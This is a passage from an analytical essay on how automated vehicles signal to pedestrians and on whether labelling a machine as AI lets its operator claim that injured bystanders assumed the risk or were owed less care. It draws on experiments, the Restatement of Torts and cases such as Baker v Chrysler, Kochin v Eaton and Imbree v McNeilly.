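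*Importance of Instruction for Pedestrian-automated Driving Car Interaction* (Liu, Hirayama and Watanabe, 2021), an earlier report on the same experiment, gives the answers for each trial. The table shows how often people strongly agreed that the car's behaviour was easy to predict.

| Situation | Strongly agreed |
|---|---|
| Human driver who waves | 56.3% |
| Driverless car, no message | 18.1% |
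| Driverless car with message, before teaching | 42.5% |
| Driverless car with message, after teaching | 60.6% |

After the teaching, people also found the car less dangerous and felt more relieved as they crossed. Their trust in it and their hesitation did not change significantly. The 27 participants whose videos survived walked about 5% more slowly than before. Liu and Hirayama suggest that people cross quickly for a waiting driver to avoid being a burden, and don't feel that pressure when the car is empty.

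Everyone went through the four situations in the same order, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. Joisten and colleagues tested people over three sessions, which gives some idea of how much practice matters. By the last session, people who saw a pulsing light felt safe on every run once the yielding car was within ten metres, while those who saw only a steady light still wavered at about five metres. But the improvement over the sessions was not statistically significant for the driverless car. It was clear only for the ordinary car, which had a visible driver and no light. People felt safe for 70% of that car's approach in the first session and 84% in the last. They were evidently getting used to standing in front of a braking car, whether or not it had a light.

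Other work suggests that people can quickly learn what a light means. Lau and colleagues cite a study in which participants needed at most three encounters to understand a light band. In a BMW simulator experiment, lights led people to cross sooner only after someone had explained what the lights meant. In a simulator at Leeds, pedestrians crossed sooner for flashing headlights than for a pulsing light band, probably because they already knew that signal from human drivers.

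Although manufacturers can explain their signals to the people who buy their cars, they can't explain them to every pedestrian, including children and visitors from abroad. If each manufacturer chooses its own signal, even attentive locals have several to learn. Bazilinskyy and colleagues add that people under stress tend to fall back on their first habits, so they argue that a signal should make sense without training even if every car uses the same one.

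The content of the lesson also matters. The five points that Liu and Hirayama taught covered how the display works normally, but not what a pedestrian would see if the car failed to detect her or if the display didn't match the car's braking. Someone who learns only the normal case learns to rely on the signal without learning when to stop.

### When the signal is wrong

Lau, Jipp and Oehl (2022), in *Toward a Holistic Communication Approach to an Automated Vehicle's Communication With Pedestrians*, showed 149 people short videos of a small car or a bus approaching through a space shared by pedestrians and vehicles. In some videos, the vehicle slowed almost to a halt. In others, it kept going at 30 km/h until the video ended with the vehicle 11 metres, or 1.3 seconds, away. The researchers had explained the vehicle's light signals beforehand, and in some videos the light pulsed to show that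 the vehicle was yielding when it was not.

Participants rated how willing they would be to cross at that moment, from 1 (very low) to 7 (very high). These are the averages for the small car:

| | No light | Steady light | Pulsing light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car slows down | 3.96 | 4.17 | 5.75 |
| Car does not slow down | 1.89 | 2.22 | 3.55 |

When a car that was not slowing showed a false light signal, people were nearly as willing to step in front of it as they were to cross in front of an unlit car that was slowing. Their sense of safety also rose, from 2.37 with no light to 3.58 with the false signal. Results for the bus were similar, even though participants thought it was more dangerous than the car.

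An average of 3.55 is still below the middle of the scale, which means many people noticed something was wrong. Video probably also exaggerates the effect, because a bright pulse shows up better on a screen than a change of speed, and people watching at home are in no danger.

Studies disagree about what people do when a vehicle's signals conflict or malfunction. According to Lau and colleagues, Dey and colleagues (2020) found that people near a real vehicle relied mainly on its movement when its light contradicted it. Kaleefathullah and colleagues (2020) found instead that people still crossed when the display was on but the car showed no sign of braking. In a 2021 study by Lee and colleagues, people took less care around a car that displayed text.

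In the track experiment in Braunschweig, some people also relied on the light alone. In the runs where the van braked late, seven of the 43 participants set off after the light had started to pulse but before the van had begun to slow. They had reason to go early, because the light had never been wrong and the researchers had asked them to cross as soon as they recognised that the van would yield. Pedestrians in a city where the signals nearly always work would have similar grounds for trusting them, so a failure would mislead the people who had learned the signal best.

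Participants would have had little time to correct a mistake. At 30 km/h, the van needed 3.3 seconds to travel from where the light began to pulse to the line they walked along. Crossing the 5.2-metre-wide road takes about 3.7 seconds at an ordinary walking pace of 1.4 metres per second. If the van had not braked, someone who stepped out half a second after the first pulse would still have been in the road when it arrived.

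A signal that usually helps can therefore lead to injuries among people who would otherwise have been safe. Suppose, with invented figures, that a fleet of taxis gives way to pedestrians a million times a year, and that a pulsing light saves one second each time. That saves about 278 hours, shared between the pedestrians and the passengers. Suppose also that on ten other occasions the light pulses but the taxi does not stop. If one pedestrian in six sets off without waiting for the taxi to brake, as one in six did on the track, then one or two people who would have waited if there had been no light will walk into the path of a moving taxi.

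Some lights don't cause this kind of mistake. In a study by Joisten and colleagues, some participants saw a light that showed the car had detected them, and had learned that only a pulse meant the car would yield. When the car drove on and the light didn't pulse, they felt no safer than people who saw a steady light, and nobody felt safe once the car was within ten metres.

Designers can also remove much of the danger by making the light pulse only when the car is braking. The Braunschweig results suggest that this would lose little of the benefit, since the pulse saved people about 1.1 seconds even when it started at the same time as the brakes. In the Japanese car park, the message appeared only after the car had stopped, which is safer but too late to save much time. Neither arrangement solves the problem of a car that starts to brake and then fails to stop, or of a second pedestrian further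 along who thinks the signal is meant for her.

### Why designers avoid "walk"

In their second survey, Bazilinskyy and colleagues compared messages written from the car's point of view, such as "Will stop", with ones written from the pedestrian's, such as "Walk", in several colours. They asked people whether they would feel safe to cross. "Walk" in green got the most "yes" answers. The researchers conclude that people find instructions clearest, but they call this a dilemma because written instructions raise problems of liability, legibility and technical feasibility.

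Volvo has advised "that we do not instruct others what to do next", saying that instructions could cause confusion. Other companies were less cautious, at least in their concept cars. Half of the 22 designs in the first survey told pedestrians only what they could or should do, and four more combined an instruction with a report about the car. One of the designs, from the Swiss company Rinspeed, projected "You can cross the street safely now!" onto the road.

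Liu and colleagues, one of whom worked for Toyota, gave two reasons for choosing "Ugokimasen". They did not want the car to command pedestrians "because of liability", and they wanted a somewhat vague message so that the effect of teaching would show. The later report explains the liability reason. The display describes the car's state, and pedestrians decide for themselves how to act on it and are "responsible for their decisions and behaviors". A manufacturer that followed this reasoning would be choosing words that pedestrians understand less well to reduce its own liability if one of them gets hurt.

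A better argument for reporting is that a car has much better information about its own brakes than about a motorcyclist overtaking it on the far side. "Will stop" covers only what the car controls, but "Walk" implies that the whole road is clear, so a pedestrian who obeys it may not look for the motorcycle. If commands turn out to be false more often than reports, designers should avoid them even where no court would hold a manufacturer liable.

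But changing the wording does not stop people from relying on the message. The light in Braunschweig was not a command, and seven people still walked before the van braked. A manufacturer fits such a signal so that pedestrians will act on it, and the vehicle's passengers get moving sooner when they do. If the signal misfires, the manufacturer can hardly treat the pedestrian's decision as entirely her own.

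The pedestrian also can't easily check the message. She can watch whether the car slows, as a careful person will, but most of the time she saves comes from acting before the braking is obvious. She can't test the sensors or find out how often the display has been wrong that month. The manufacturer and the operator can do both, and they can take a faulty car off the road. If they have to pay for injuries caused by false signals, they have a financial reason to do these things. That reason is much weaker if the pedestrian, who faces the same danger either way, bears the loss because the display showed only "not moving".

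## When knowing about a danger counts as accepting it

A manufacturer that wants the pedestrian to bear that loss needs a legal ground, and it may seem to have one because she saw the display's message and stepped out anyway. This defence is called assumption of risk, or in older cases *volenti non fit injuria*, which means roughly that a willing person suffers no legal wrong. If the defence fully succeeds, she recovers nothing, even if the manufacturer was careless.

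### What the defendant has to prove

The best-known statement of the defence is in the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of American injury law that the American Law Institute published in 1965. The Restatement doesn't bind courts, but they often follow it. Of its seven sections on assumption of risk, these five set out what the defence requires:

- **496A, the general rule.** A person who voluntarily takes on a risk arising from someone else's negligent or reckless conduct cannot recover for the harm it causes.
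- **496B, express acceptance.** She may accept the risk in so many words, by contract or otherwise.
- **496C, implied acceptance.** She may also accept it by her conduct, if she fully understands the risk and still chooses to enter or stay within its reach in a way that shows she is willing to accept it.
- **496D, knowledge.** She must know that the risk exists and appreciate how unreasonable it is.
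- **496E, free choice.** Her choice is not voluntary if the defendant's wrongdoing left her no reasonable alternative way to avoid harm, or to exercise a right that the defendant may not take from her.

Amy Stein's *Assuming the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which examines how the defence might apply to AI, divides knowledge into three requirements. The injured person must know the facts that make a situation dangerous, know that it is dangerous, and appreciate the nature and extent of the danger. Someone walking behind a delivery robot might know that it is reversing and that a reversing robot can knock people over, without knowing that this one cannot detect people behind it. That person meets the first two requirements but not the third. The defendant has to prove all three, and also that the person took the risk voluntarily.

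In most states, the court asks what the particular person who was injured understood about the danger. In examples collected by Stein, courts rejected the defence that the injured person had accepted the risk when it was used against a novice skier who had never boarded a chairlift, and against a child who had climbed on the same playground equipment for more than four years. They accepted it against an electrician with over a decade's experience of live wires and a worker trained on a moulding robot.

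Knowing about a danger in general is not enough to count as accepting it. A federal court in Minnesota held that a mechanic's knowledge that welding was risky did not establish the defence when drilling set off a flame. But a person can accept a machine's risks without understanding how it works, just as train passengers accept the risks of travel though few could explain the brakes.

Even so, it is hard to prove that someone knew enough about an AI system's dangers to have accepted them. Stein gives the example of a Tesla on Autopilot that crashed into a truck because it did not recognise the white trailer against a bright sky. A driver could have read a good deal about Autopilot without learning of that weakness. Developers often discover such weaknesses only when something goes wrong, and users can hardly accept a risk that the developers have not found.

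The focus on what a person actually knew also means, oddly, that a passer-by who carefully reads the notice on a robot gives its operator a better defence than one who ignores it. Stein would have courts ask what a reasonable person would have understood, and would expect makers of AI to disclose more. People could then no longer improve their claims by not reading. But an operator could use a notice against a tired commuter who never saw it, by arguing that a reasonable person would have. Stein's proposal makes more sense for buyers, who have time to read, than for people in the street.

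### Express and implied, primary and secondary

Express acceptance usually means a signed waiver, like those ski resorts and climbing centres use. At least 46 states allowed such waivers in January 2022, according to Stein, though they often cover only ordinary carelessness. Courts refuse to enforce them where one side had so little bargaining power that it had no real choice, or where the defendant owes a duty to the public, as a railway does. A pedestrian has signed nothing, so the operator of a driverless taxi would have to show that she accepted the risk by her conduct.

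The Supreme Court of California's *Knight v. Jewett* (1992) is the state's leading case on implied acceptance. Kendra Knight sued Michael Jewett over injuries he caused her in an informal game of touch football. Only three justices signed the main opinion, as the court noted in a later case about skiing, but California courts have kept using its distinction between primary and secondary assumption of risk.

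*Tan v. Goddard*, a California appeal, distinguishes primary from secondary assumption of risk. In a primary case, the defendant owed the injured person no duty of care and so was not negligent, as when one footballer collides with another in ordinary play. In a secondary case, the defendant breached a duty of care, but the injured person's own negligence may offset the breach. This would apply if the owner of a pitch carelessly left a hole in it and a player saw the hole but ran across it anyway.

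Primary assumption of risk depends mainly on which risks are part of the activity. In *Nalwa v. Cedar Fair* (2012), a woman broke her wrist on a bumper-car ride. The Supreme Court of California applied this doctrine, under which an operator has no duty of ordinary care to protect riders from risks inherent in the ride.

In *Nalwa*, the court called recreation "voluntary in a manner employment and daily transportation are not". That would answer a taxi company that tried to extend this reasoning by arguing that meeting self-driving cars is now an inherent risk of walking in a city. Unlike people who ride bumper cars because they enjoy the bumps, the woman with the pushchair crosses the road because she lives on the other side. The company would need to rely on secondary assumption against her.

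### How much of the defence is left

Stein describes the defence as "alive and well in the majority of the country". By her count, every state except Massachusetts and Connecticut keeps some form of it. Eleven American jurisdictions keep every form as a separate defence.

These figures make the defence look more useful against bystanders than it is. More than half of the states have rejected part of it, and most of those have rejected secondary assumption as a complete defence. In those states, knowingly taking a risk usually only reduces a person's damages under comparative fault. Much of Stein's count of 48 states is based on express waivers and sporting cases, which do not help an operator whose robot has run over a stranger's foot.

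The American Law Institute has also partly abandoned the position it took in the 1965 sections. Marchant and Lindor (2012) note in *The Coming Collision Between Autonomous Vehicles and the Liability System* that the Institute's Restatement (Third), published in 2000, rejects a general defence of assumption of risk outside contracts.

### From the early adopter to the passer-by

Stein sorts injuries from AI into five settings, according to how freely the injured person chose to deal with the machine.

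| Setting | What the person chose | Stein's view of the "voluntary" element | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private use | To use the device | Strongest case | An early adopter trying out a new device |
| Someone else's home | To visit, and perhaps to use the device | Depends on the guest | A visitor whose voice a smart speaker records |
| Shop or other business | To go in, though perhaps not to meet a robot | Uncertain | A customer among robots that check the shelves |
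| Workplace | To take or keep the job | Much weaker | A worker killed when a robot entered her area |
| Public place | To be out in public | Weakest case | A pedestrian hit by Uber's self-driving test car |

The order is persuasive as a ranking of how much choice people have, but not of how much they know. An early adopter may be delighted with a machine he doesn't understand, while a factory worker may have had a week's training on the robot that injures her. Most American workers cannot sue their employer for negligence because workers' compensation takes the place of that claim, but they can sue the robot's manufacturer. Some manufacturers have defeated such suits by showing that the worker ignored training and safety procedures. In one such case, a man knew it was dangerous to repair a carpet-forming machine himself and bypassed every safety precaution to do it.

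A warning does not always shift much of the blame to the person warned, however. Stein describes an electrician who put his ladder too close to a robot under repair. Plant workers told him to move it, but he declined. The robot hit the ladder and he fell. The jury found him only 2% at fault and awarded him more than $3.5 million, partly because the supervisor on duty knew little about robots. The electrician had been clearly told about the danger from that particular robot and had time to act, so he was far better warned than a passer-by who sees a label.

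In the 1920s, Wisconsin's courts held that a guest in a car accepted the driver's known inexperience, and that a passenger who noticed bad driving had to protest or lose his claim. The state gave up this approach in 1962, largely because drivers by then had insurance. The same rule today might require a guest to object to her host's household robot before it harmed her.

A shop could strengthen its defence with a sign at the door saying that robots work in the aisles. Customers would then at least know that they were going to meet robots, and could shop elsewhere if there was anywhere else to shop. A street has no entrance where everyone would see such a sign. Stein considers the defence weakest there because bystanders usually don't know about the particular risk and do not consent to it "merely by being out in the world". She mentions a robot in a Chinese shopping mall that wrongly got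 onto an escalator and toppled onto two people. They had chosen to go to the mall but could hardly have foreseen the robot.

Uber's self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Stein believes the company could not have relied on the defence, but the case settled and no court decided the point. Marchant and Lindor had reached a similar view in 2012. They thought the defence might apply to the owner of a self-driving vehicle and possibly to its passengers, but not to people in the other vehicle in a collision.

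### When courts have faced the question

American courts have not excluded bystanders from the defence altogether. The decisions are few and less clear than short summaries suggest.

The oldest case is *Bradley v. Andrews*, from the Supreme Court of Vermont in 1879. On the evening of 3 July 1875, a boy of about thirteen was letting off fireworks in a village street, surrounded by a large crowd. He fired two balls from a Roman candle high up the street. Someone called for the crowd to fall back and for him to aim down the street. He turned round and lowered the candle, and the fourth ball hit another boy.

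The defence argued that the injured boy had contributed to the accident by being there. The court answered that, if so, everyone knocked down or shot in a street would have contributed to it, and it upheld the judgment for the boy's father, who had brought the claim. Stein cites the case for the rule that bystanders who did not intend to watch a display have not accepted its risks. But the boy was part of the crowd that the fireworks had drawn, and the court discussed contributory negligence without mentioning assumption of risk. That makes the case more helpful to pedestrians than Stein's reading does, because even someone who has stopped to look at a danger keeps his right to be in the street. In 1892, however, a Massachusetts court held that a voluntary spectator at a fireworks display had assumed the risk of injury.

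In *Barr v. Rivinius, Inc* (Appellate Court of Illinois, 1978), James Barr had been operating a machine for surfacing the edges of a road. After it broke down, a colleague pushed it forward with a road grader at about one mile an hour while Barr stood 15 to 20 feet in front of it with his back turned. A front wheel caught his leg, which surgeons had to amputate below the knee. He sued the manufacturer for leaving the wheels unguarded.

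Barr lost. The court decided that the manufacturer could not have foreseen such an accident, and that Barr or the driver had caused it by not keeping a lookout. It also said that the manufacturer could not have relied on assumption of risk. That defence rests on the idea that someone who knows a product is dangerous can stop using it, but a bystander has no control over the product. The court's comments on this defence were not necessary to the decision, so they don't bind later courts, but the reasoning suits AI agents well, because a pedestrian cannot switch off a delivery robot.

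Barry, the third judge in *Barr v. Rivinius, Inc*, disagreed. He wrote that bystanders can assume a risk if they knew of the dangerous condition, understood it, and voluntarily entered or stayed in the area. But Barry would still have given Barr a new trial, because the trial judge had not told the jury that the choice must be voluntary.

Two other courts have allowed the defence against bystanders. One was the California Court of Appeal, in *Baker v. Chrysler Corp* (1976). Scott Baker was walking along a dark street, facing the oncoming traffic, when he jogged across in front of a Dodge that was approaching at about 35 miles an hour with its headlights on. The driver braked and swerved but hit him. Baker sued the car's manufacturer, claiming that metal around the headlight had made his injuries worse.

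The court held that "even bystanders are subject to the defense". Baker did not need to know about the metal or foresee the exact accident, but he did have to know that he was putting himself in danger of being hit by that car. His choice also had to be unreasonable, not just voluntary. The trial judge had left out the unreasonableness requirement, but Baker's proposed instruction had too, so the verdict for Chrysler stood.

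*Baker* would help the operator of a driverless taxi defend against a claim by someone who ran out in front of it, but labelling the taxi as driverless would add little to that defence. Baker knew of the danger because he saw a car bearing down on him, and he would have known of it whoever or whatever was driving.

### The forklift without a beeper

The case most similar to one involving a labelled robot is *Kochin v. Eaton Corp* (1992), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Indiana. Lillian Kochin worked at a packaging company, where a colleague reversed a forklift into her near a water fountain. On the evidence most favourable to the manufacturer, she stepped out without looking, although she knew that forklifts reversed through that area.

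Kochin complained that the manufacturer had not fitted the forklift with a mirror, a flashing light or a beeper, though Stein's one-sentence account could give the impression that it had all three. Kochin's employer had added a rotating yellow light that was meant to run whenever the forklift did, and the jury heard evidence about whether it was working that day.

Kochin argued that only users of a product can assume its risks. The judge looked for bystander cases from every state and found just four. He rejected her argument, reasoning that the missing devices would have warned bystanders, not the driver, so only a bystander could have accepted the risk of doing without them.

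An operator could build on this. A robot's lights and notices also address the people around it, so those people could accept whatever risks the lights and notices reveal. It is the best authority an operator has for applying the defence to strangers, but it has several weaknesses:

- The jury found that the forklift was not defective, so it never had to decide whether Kochin had accepted any risk.
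- Indiana's statute gave the defence against a "user or consumer" who knew of the defect and unreasonably went on using the product. Kochin was not using the forklift.
- A rear-view mirror mainly helps a driver to see who is behind, as Kochin's own complaint pointed out.
- She stepped out without looking. An Illinois court, in a case about a meat slicer that Stein cites, required a "considered choice" and held that momentary inattention was not one.

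The judge also assumed that somebody must be able to accept the risk of a missing warning. But the people who most need a forklift's beeper are those who have forgotten about the forklift. If a warning exists to protect people who are not paying attention, it would be sensible to hold that nobody accepts the risk of its absence.

Besides, the devices in *Kochin* would have given her specific information. A beeper is an intention signal because it alerts people nearby that a machine is moving backwards now. An identity label on a robot is more like the word "forklift" painted on the side, which would have given Kochin no useful information.

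A more informative notice helped the defendant in the English case of *Cummings v Granger*, reported in 1977. A scrap dealer in east London let an untrained Alsatian loose in his yard at night and put up a large sign reading "Beware of the dog". A barmaid who worked nearby and knew about the dog followed a friend into the yard, and it bit her badly. The Court of Appeal held that she had voluntarily accepted the risk. The dealer also had a separate defence, because she was trespassing and keeping the dog there was not unreasonable.

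The sign named the danger, and she already knew the dog. She had no right to enter the yard and could easily have stayed out. A pedestrian who meets a robot with an AI label on a public pavement is in a very different position. Parliament also did not think a sign was enough on its own. The Guard Dogs Act 1975, passed after the attack, requires a notice at each entrance and also requires a handler to control the dog unless it is secured.

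### "It was labelled, and you carried on"

Written out in full, the argument against someone injured by a labelled agent has five premises:

1. The agent had a label identifying it as an AI.
2. She noticed the label and understood it.
3. Because she knew it was an AI, she knew of the danger that injured her.
4. She could reasonably have avoided that danger and chose not to.
5. A person who knowingly and freely runs a risk must bear the loss.

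An operator can prove with a photograph that the label was there, but it is harder to prove that the claimant noticed it. Fewer than a third of drivers on Maryland's freeways took a long look at a car covered in lettering, though others may have glanced at it. Even the claimant's own testimony may not settle the matter, because some people in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment remembered a label they had never seen. A claimant might sincerely admit to reading a notice that was never there.

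Even if she did read it, the argument usually fails, because "this is an AI" does not describe a danger. The same words apply to a delivery robot that cannot see behind itself and a booking agent that mishears numbers. She cannot tell from them which of these faults to expect, how often it occurs or what to do about it. Under the Restatement's test, knowing that the machine is an AI does not amount to knowing of the risk.

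Some people take the label as reassurance. In the Dutch road test, drivers indicated they would pull out closer in front of a car marked as self-driving than an ordinary one. An operator that advertises its cars as safer than human drivers would find it awkward to argue in court that its label was a warning.

An operator should not be able to argue that people accept the risk of AI mistakes just because everybody knows AI makes them. Everybody knows that human drivers make mistakes too, but courts do not treat crossing the road as consent to careless driving. Baker accepted the risk of being hit by one particular car, which he could see coming. If general knowledge of human error counted as acceptance, Chrysler would have had the same defence against a pedestrian who looked both ways and stepped onto an empty road.

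This reply may become stronger over time. Stein observes that courts have often become more willing to apply the defence as a technology and its dangers became familiar, citing railways as an example. Someone who has lived among delivery robots for five years may know that they swerve at kerbs. But she will have learned this by watching them, and an operator could prove she knew without relying on a label.

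Whether a third party could have avoided the danger depends on who she is. A restaurateur can hang up the phone, but a pedestrian has a right to use the street. Under section 496E, the pedestrian's choice is not voluntary if the operator's wrongdoing left her no other reasonable way to exercise that right. She also needs time to choose, so she has made no decision if a robot turns into her path a second before it hits her.

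Some people do choose to take a risk. A driver who cuts in front of a driverless taxi for fun knows he may cause a crash and could have waited, so he would probably lose at least part of his claim. The label could help him, though, because he can argue that it made him think the risk was very small. *Baker* suggests that a court would give this argument little weight, since he knew he was putting himself in front of a moving car.

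Someone who makes a free and informed choice to face a danger does not always lose her claim. Stein borrows an example of two men who enter a burning building, one to rescue a child and the other to fetch a favourite hat. Courts disagree about whether the rescuer should lose his claim, but under *Baker* he would keep it because his choice was reasonable. A pedestrian who walks across a marked crossing in front of a car that seems to be giving way also makes a reasonable choice.

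The argument can succeed if the notice gives more information. For example, a robot might have a sign on its back reading "Cannot detect people behind it. Keep clear." A man reads the sign and, although the pavement is wide and empty, crouches behind the robot to take a photograph. It reverses over his hand. He knew of the danger, understood it and could easily have kept away, so he might recover no damages in a state that keeps the full defence.

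The disclosures that most help a careful person therefore also most help the operator in court. Marchant and Lindor argue that the defence would work only if a car manufacturer disclosed the likely ways its vehicle could fail and roughly how probable they were. Stein sees an advantage in this, since a company that wants the defence has a reason to explain its technology better. That may be fair to a buyer, who can read the explanation and choose another car, but a passer-by gets the information only when the robot is already beside her, if she gets it at all.

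### The pharmacy with one phone line

A counterparty can have as little choice as a bystander. Suppose a small town has one pharmacy, and an AI agent answers its only phone line. Mrs Hale comes home one evening with new heart tablets and finds the instructions smudged. She rings the pharmacy, and the agent tells her it is an AI. She asks how many tablets to take. The agent reads from another patient's record and tells her two, when the right answer is one. She collapses after three days on the double dose.

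The pharmacy's lawyer might argue that she knew she was talking to an AI and took its advice anyway. She did hear the label identifying it as an AI, but she did not know that it could mix up patients' records. The pharmacy had also put the agent on the line to answer such questions, which gave her a reason to trust its answer.

If Mrs Hale had been talking to a human pharmacist on the same call, she would have known that she was talking to a person and that people make mistakes. Nobody would say that she had therefore accepted the risk of a wrong dose. With the label, she knows whether her adviser is a person or an AI, but that knowledge doesn't excuse carelessness by either.

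She also could not have judged how large the risk was. If the agent answers 200 questions about doses a day and gets one in 5,000 wrong, it gives about fifteen wrong answers a year. The pharmacy can find the error rate by checking its records, but a caller cannot tell whether it is one in 5,000 or one in 50.

It also matters what else she could have done. She might have waited until the shop opened, but missing a dose of heart medicine can be dangerous. She might have called a hospital, though people don't usually do that to ask about a smudged packet. The table gives estimates of how the pharmacy's position would change if it offered her more options, in a state that keeps the full defence.

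| What Mrs Hale hears | Did she know of the danger? | Did she have a reasonable choice? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI label only | No | Doubtful | The defence fails |
| The label, and "press 1 for a pharmacist", who answers promptly | No | Yes | The defence fails, because she had no particular reason to press 1 |
| The label, and "this assistant sometimes reads out another patient's dose", with no pharmacist available | Yes, if she took it in | Doubtful | The defence probably fails |
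| The same warning, with a pharmacist available | Yes, if she took it in | Yes | The defence has a real chance |

Letting her speak to a pharmacist would help her more than any wording, because she could check the dose. It would be strange for a pharmacy to give the warning in the last two rows. If it knows that its agent reads out other patients' doses, it should stop using the agent on calls.

The pharmacy might instead have the agent announce that callers who stay on the line accept responsibility for any mistakes. This would be an attempted express waiver, and Stein lists access to medical attention among the areas where courts have most often struck down waivers.

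The defence is even weaker if the tablets are for someone else. Suppose Mrs Hale rang about her grandson's medicine and the boy took the double dose. He did not hear the label or decide to trust the agent. In his dissent in *Barr*, Barry pointed to an earlier Illinois decision that a company's acceptance of a product's risks did not count against its injured employee. By the same reasoning, Mrs Hale's decision to rely on the agent would not count against her grandson, who would keep his claim against the pharmacy.

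## Whether a label lowers the care owed

A deployer that can't show that the injured person accepted a danger can still argue that its label told people what to expect, so it didn't have to be as careful around them. Assumption of risk excuses a defendant who was careless, whereas under this argument the defendant was never careless, so even someone who didn't notice the label might lose.

Learner drivers in Britain and Australia have carried a label of this kind for decades. Their L-plates warn people nearby that the driver may brake late or turn too wide. If a visible sign of limited ability lowered the care a driver owed, learners would owe less care than other drivers.

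### The learner and the lamp post

Learner drivers in England owe the same standard of care as experienced drivers, as the Court of Appeal held in *Nettleship v Weston* in 1971. Eric Nettleship agreed to teach a friend's wife, Lavinia Weston, to drive, after checking that her insurance would cover him. During a lesson she hit a lamp post and he broke a kneecap. A criminal court convicted her of careless driving, but the judge who heard Nettleship's claim for damages dismissed it, finding that Nettleship had accepted the risk.

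On appeal, Weston argued that the court should allow for her inexperience because her instructor knew about it. The judges held that she owed him the care of a competent, experienced driver. Lord Denning said that a learner may be doing his best, but "his incompetent best is not good enough". He reasoned that a learner cannot plead inexperience in a criminal court, or against a pedestrian she hits or an ordinary passenger, and he saw no reason to treat the instructor differently.

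Another of the judges, Megaw, pointed out that many things affect a person's ability to take care, and that they are hard to determine. If knowing about a weakness lowered the standard, the care a driver owed each passenger would depend on what that passenger knew. An inexperienced doctor would owe less care to a patient who had asked about his experience than to one who hadn't.

The court also rejected the defence that Nettleship had accepted the risk. In Lord Denning's view, the defence applies only if the injured person agreed, expressly or by implication, to give up any claim for negligence. Knowing about the risk and being willing to run it are not enough. Nettleship had asked about the insurance, which showed that he had not agreed to give up his claim.

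Nettleship still lost half his damages. Lord Denning treated the two of them as driving the car jointly and held them equally responsible, as there was no evidence to the contrary. According to Kidner's *The variable standard of care, contributory negligence and volenti* (1991), Megaw disagreed and would not have reduced the damages.

Instructors cannot always recover damages from their pupils. In *Hinkson v Holder* (1990), a case from Barbados, a professional instructor told a pupil that he was not ready for his driving test. The pupil insisted on taking it, so the instructor took his $100 fee, lent him the van and warned him not to hit it. The pupil reversed into two poles. The Divisional Court held that the instructor had accepted the risk and could not recover the $800 he claimed for repairs and lost earnings. But the instructor could have refused to lend the van, whereas a pedestrian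 has no such control over what comes down the pavement.

### Australia's lower standard

Australian law made an allowance for learner drivers from 1986 to 2008. In *Cook v Cook* (1986), an inexperienced and unlicensed driver hit a pole and injured the passenger supervising her. Australia's highest court held that she owed that passenger only the care reasonably expected of an inexperienced driver. Four of the five judges relied on the relationship between pupil and instructor. The passenger was supervising because the driver lacked skill, and they thought it irrational to ignore that when deciding what care the driver owed her.

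The fifth judge, Brennan, relied on the passenger's knowledge that the driver was inexperienced. His reasoning would help a deployer more, because a label can inform a stranger without making her the robot's instructor.

Under *Cook*, learners still owed full care to other road users, who could see the L-plates, and usually to other passengers. The lower standard did not help the driver in *Cook* either, because, as Kidner notes, her driving fell below it.

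In *Imbree v McNeilly* (2008), the High Court of Australia abandoned the rule. Paul Imbree had let Jesse McNeilly, aged sixteen, drive a four-wheel-drive car on a gravel road in the Northern Territory. McNeilly had no licence or learner's permit. Their group had tried to get him a permit on the way, but the offices were closed. He swerved to avoid a piece of tyre, ignored Imbree's shout to brake, then turned sharply back and accelerated. The car rolled over, and Imbree was left tetraplegic.

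The main judgment used L-plates to show what was wrong with *Cook*. Other road users can see the plates, and other passengers usually know the driver is learning, yet a learner owes all of them the care of a reasonable driver. If their knowledge doesn't lower the standard, a supervisor's knowledge can't either. Both sides had accepted that L-plates make no difference to what a learner owes people outside the car, so the court could treat that point as a premise without deciding it, which suggests how firmly settled the rule is.

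*Cook* had also proved hard to apply. Judges had to separate mistakes due to inexperience from ordinary carelessness, and to imagine a typical inexperienced driver without knowing whether that driver had been learning for a week or a year. Four lower-court judges had tried this on the facts of *Imbree* and reached four different results. A court that tried to define the care owed by "a reasonable AI" would have the same trouble, since a model's abilities can change with each update.

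Goh (2009), in *Imbree v. McNeilly*, describes the English principle, to which Australia returned, that the standard of care depends on the type of activity and not on the category of person doing it. On that principle, a company that sends machines along a pavement owes the care that the activity requires, whether a person or a program steers them.

Justice Kirby thought the court could justify the change only because Australian drivers must have insurance. Without it, he wrote, courts would hardly make a teenager liable for millions of dollars. Chief Justice Gleeson replied that insurance exists because cars can do so much harm, and that it would be incoherent to set a different standard wherever insurance is optional. The disagreement could matter for software agents because their deployers often have no legal duty to insure. Kirby's reasoning gives people harmed by these agents less support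 than Gleeson's does. But Kirby was worried about ruining an individual driver, and a large technology company is not in that position.

### What an operator can take from the L-plate

Learner drivers have a better case for leniency than most deployers of AI agents. They can become competent only by practising on real roads, as every competent driver once did. A company can test a delivery robot in a closed yard for as long as it likes, although it will not find every problem there that it would find on a street.

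The L-plate also comes with restrictions. In the Northern Territory, a learner had to pass a test on the road rules and have a fully licensed driver in the front passenger seat, who was liable for the learner's traffic offences. Elsewhere in Australia, learners have lower speed limits. Much of the protection comes from these duties, as it did with the Victorian red flag. An operator that compares its AI label to an L-plate should be able to say who is supervising the AI.

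Known limitations can even call for more care. Gleeson thought it might be reasonable to expect McNeilly to be more cautious than an experienced driver in some respects. He also noted that a person may be negligent simply by taking on an activity without the skill to do it safely. Suppose a robot has a sign on its back saying it cannot detect people behind it. The sign proves the operator knew about the blind spot, and a court could ask why the robot was reversing on a busy pavement at all.

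An American court took a similar view of automation in 1949. Marchant and Lindor describe a collision between two planes, one of which was on autopilot. The judge blamed that plane's pilot and called the duty to keep "a proper and constant lookout" unavoidable. Using autopilot did not reduce the care the pilot owed the people in the other plane.

The argument for a lower standard is stronger when someone chooses a cheaper or less skilled service. In *Imbree*, the High Court of Australia discussed an old example of a man who gives his watch to a blacksmith to mend. The man can't expect a watchmaker's skill, though the court added that a sensible blacksmith might refuse the job. In 1938, an English judge held that a jeweller who pierced a customer's ears had to take the care of a jeweller, not a surgeon.

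Kidner would extend this to people who did not know the defendant's skills were limited, if the defendant had taken reasonable steps to bring those limits to a reasonable person's attention. A label could be such a step. If a shopkeeper hires a bookkeeping agent labelled "AI, not an accountant" for a tenth of an accountant's fee, a court might well expect less of it.

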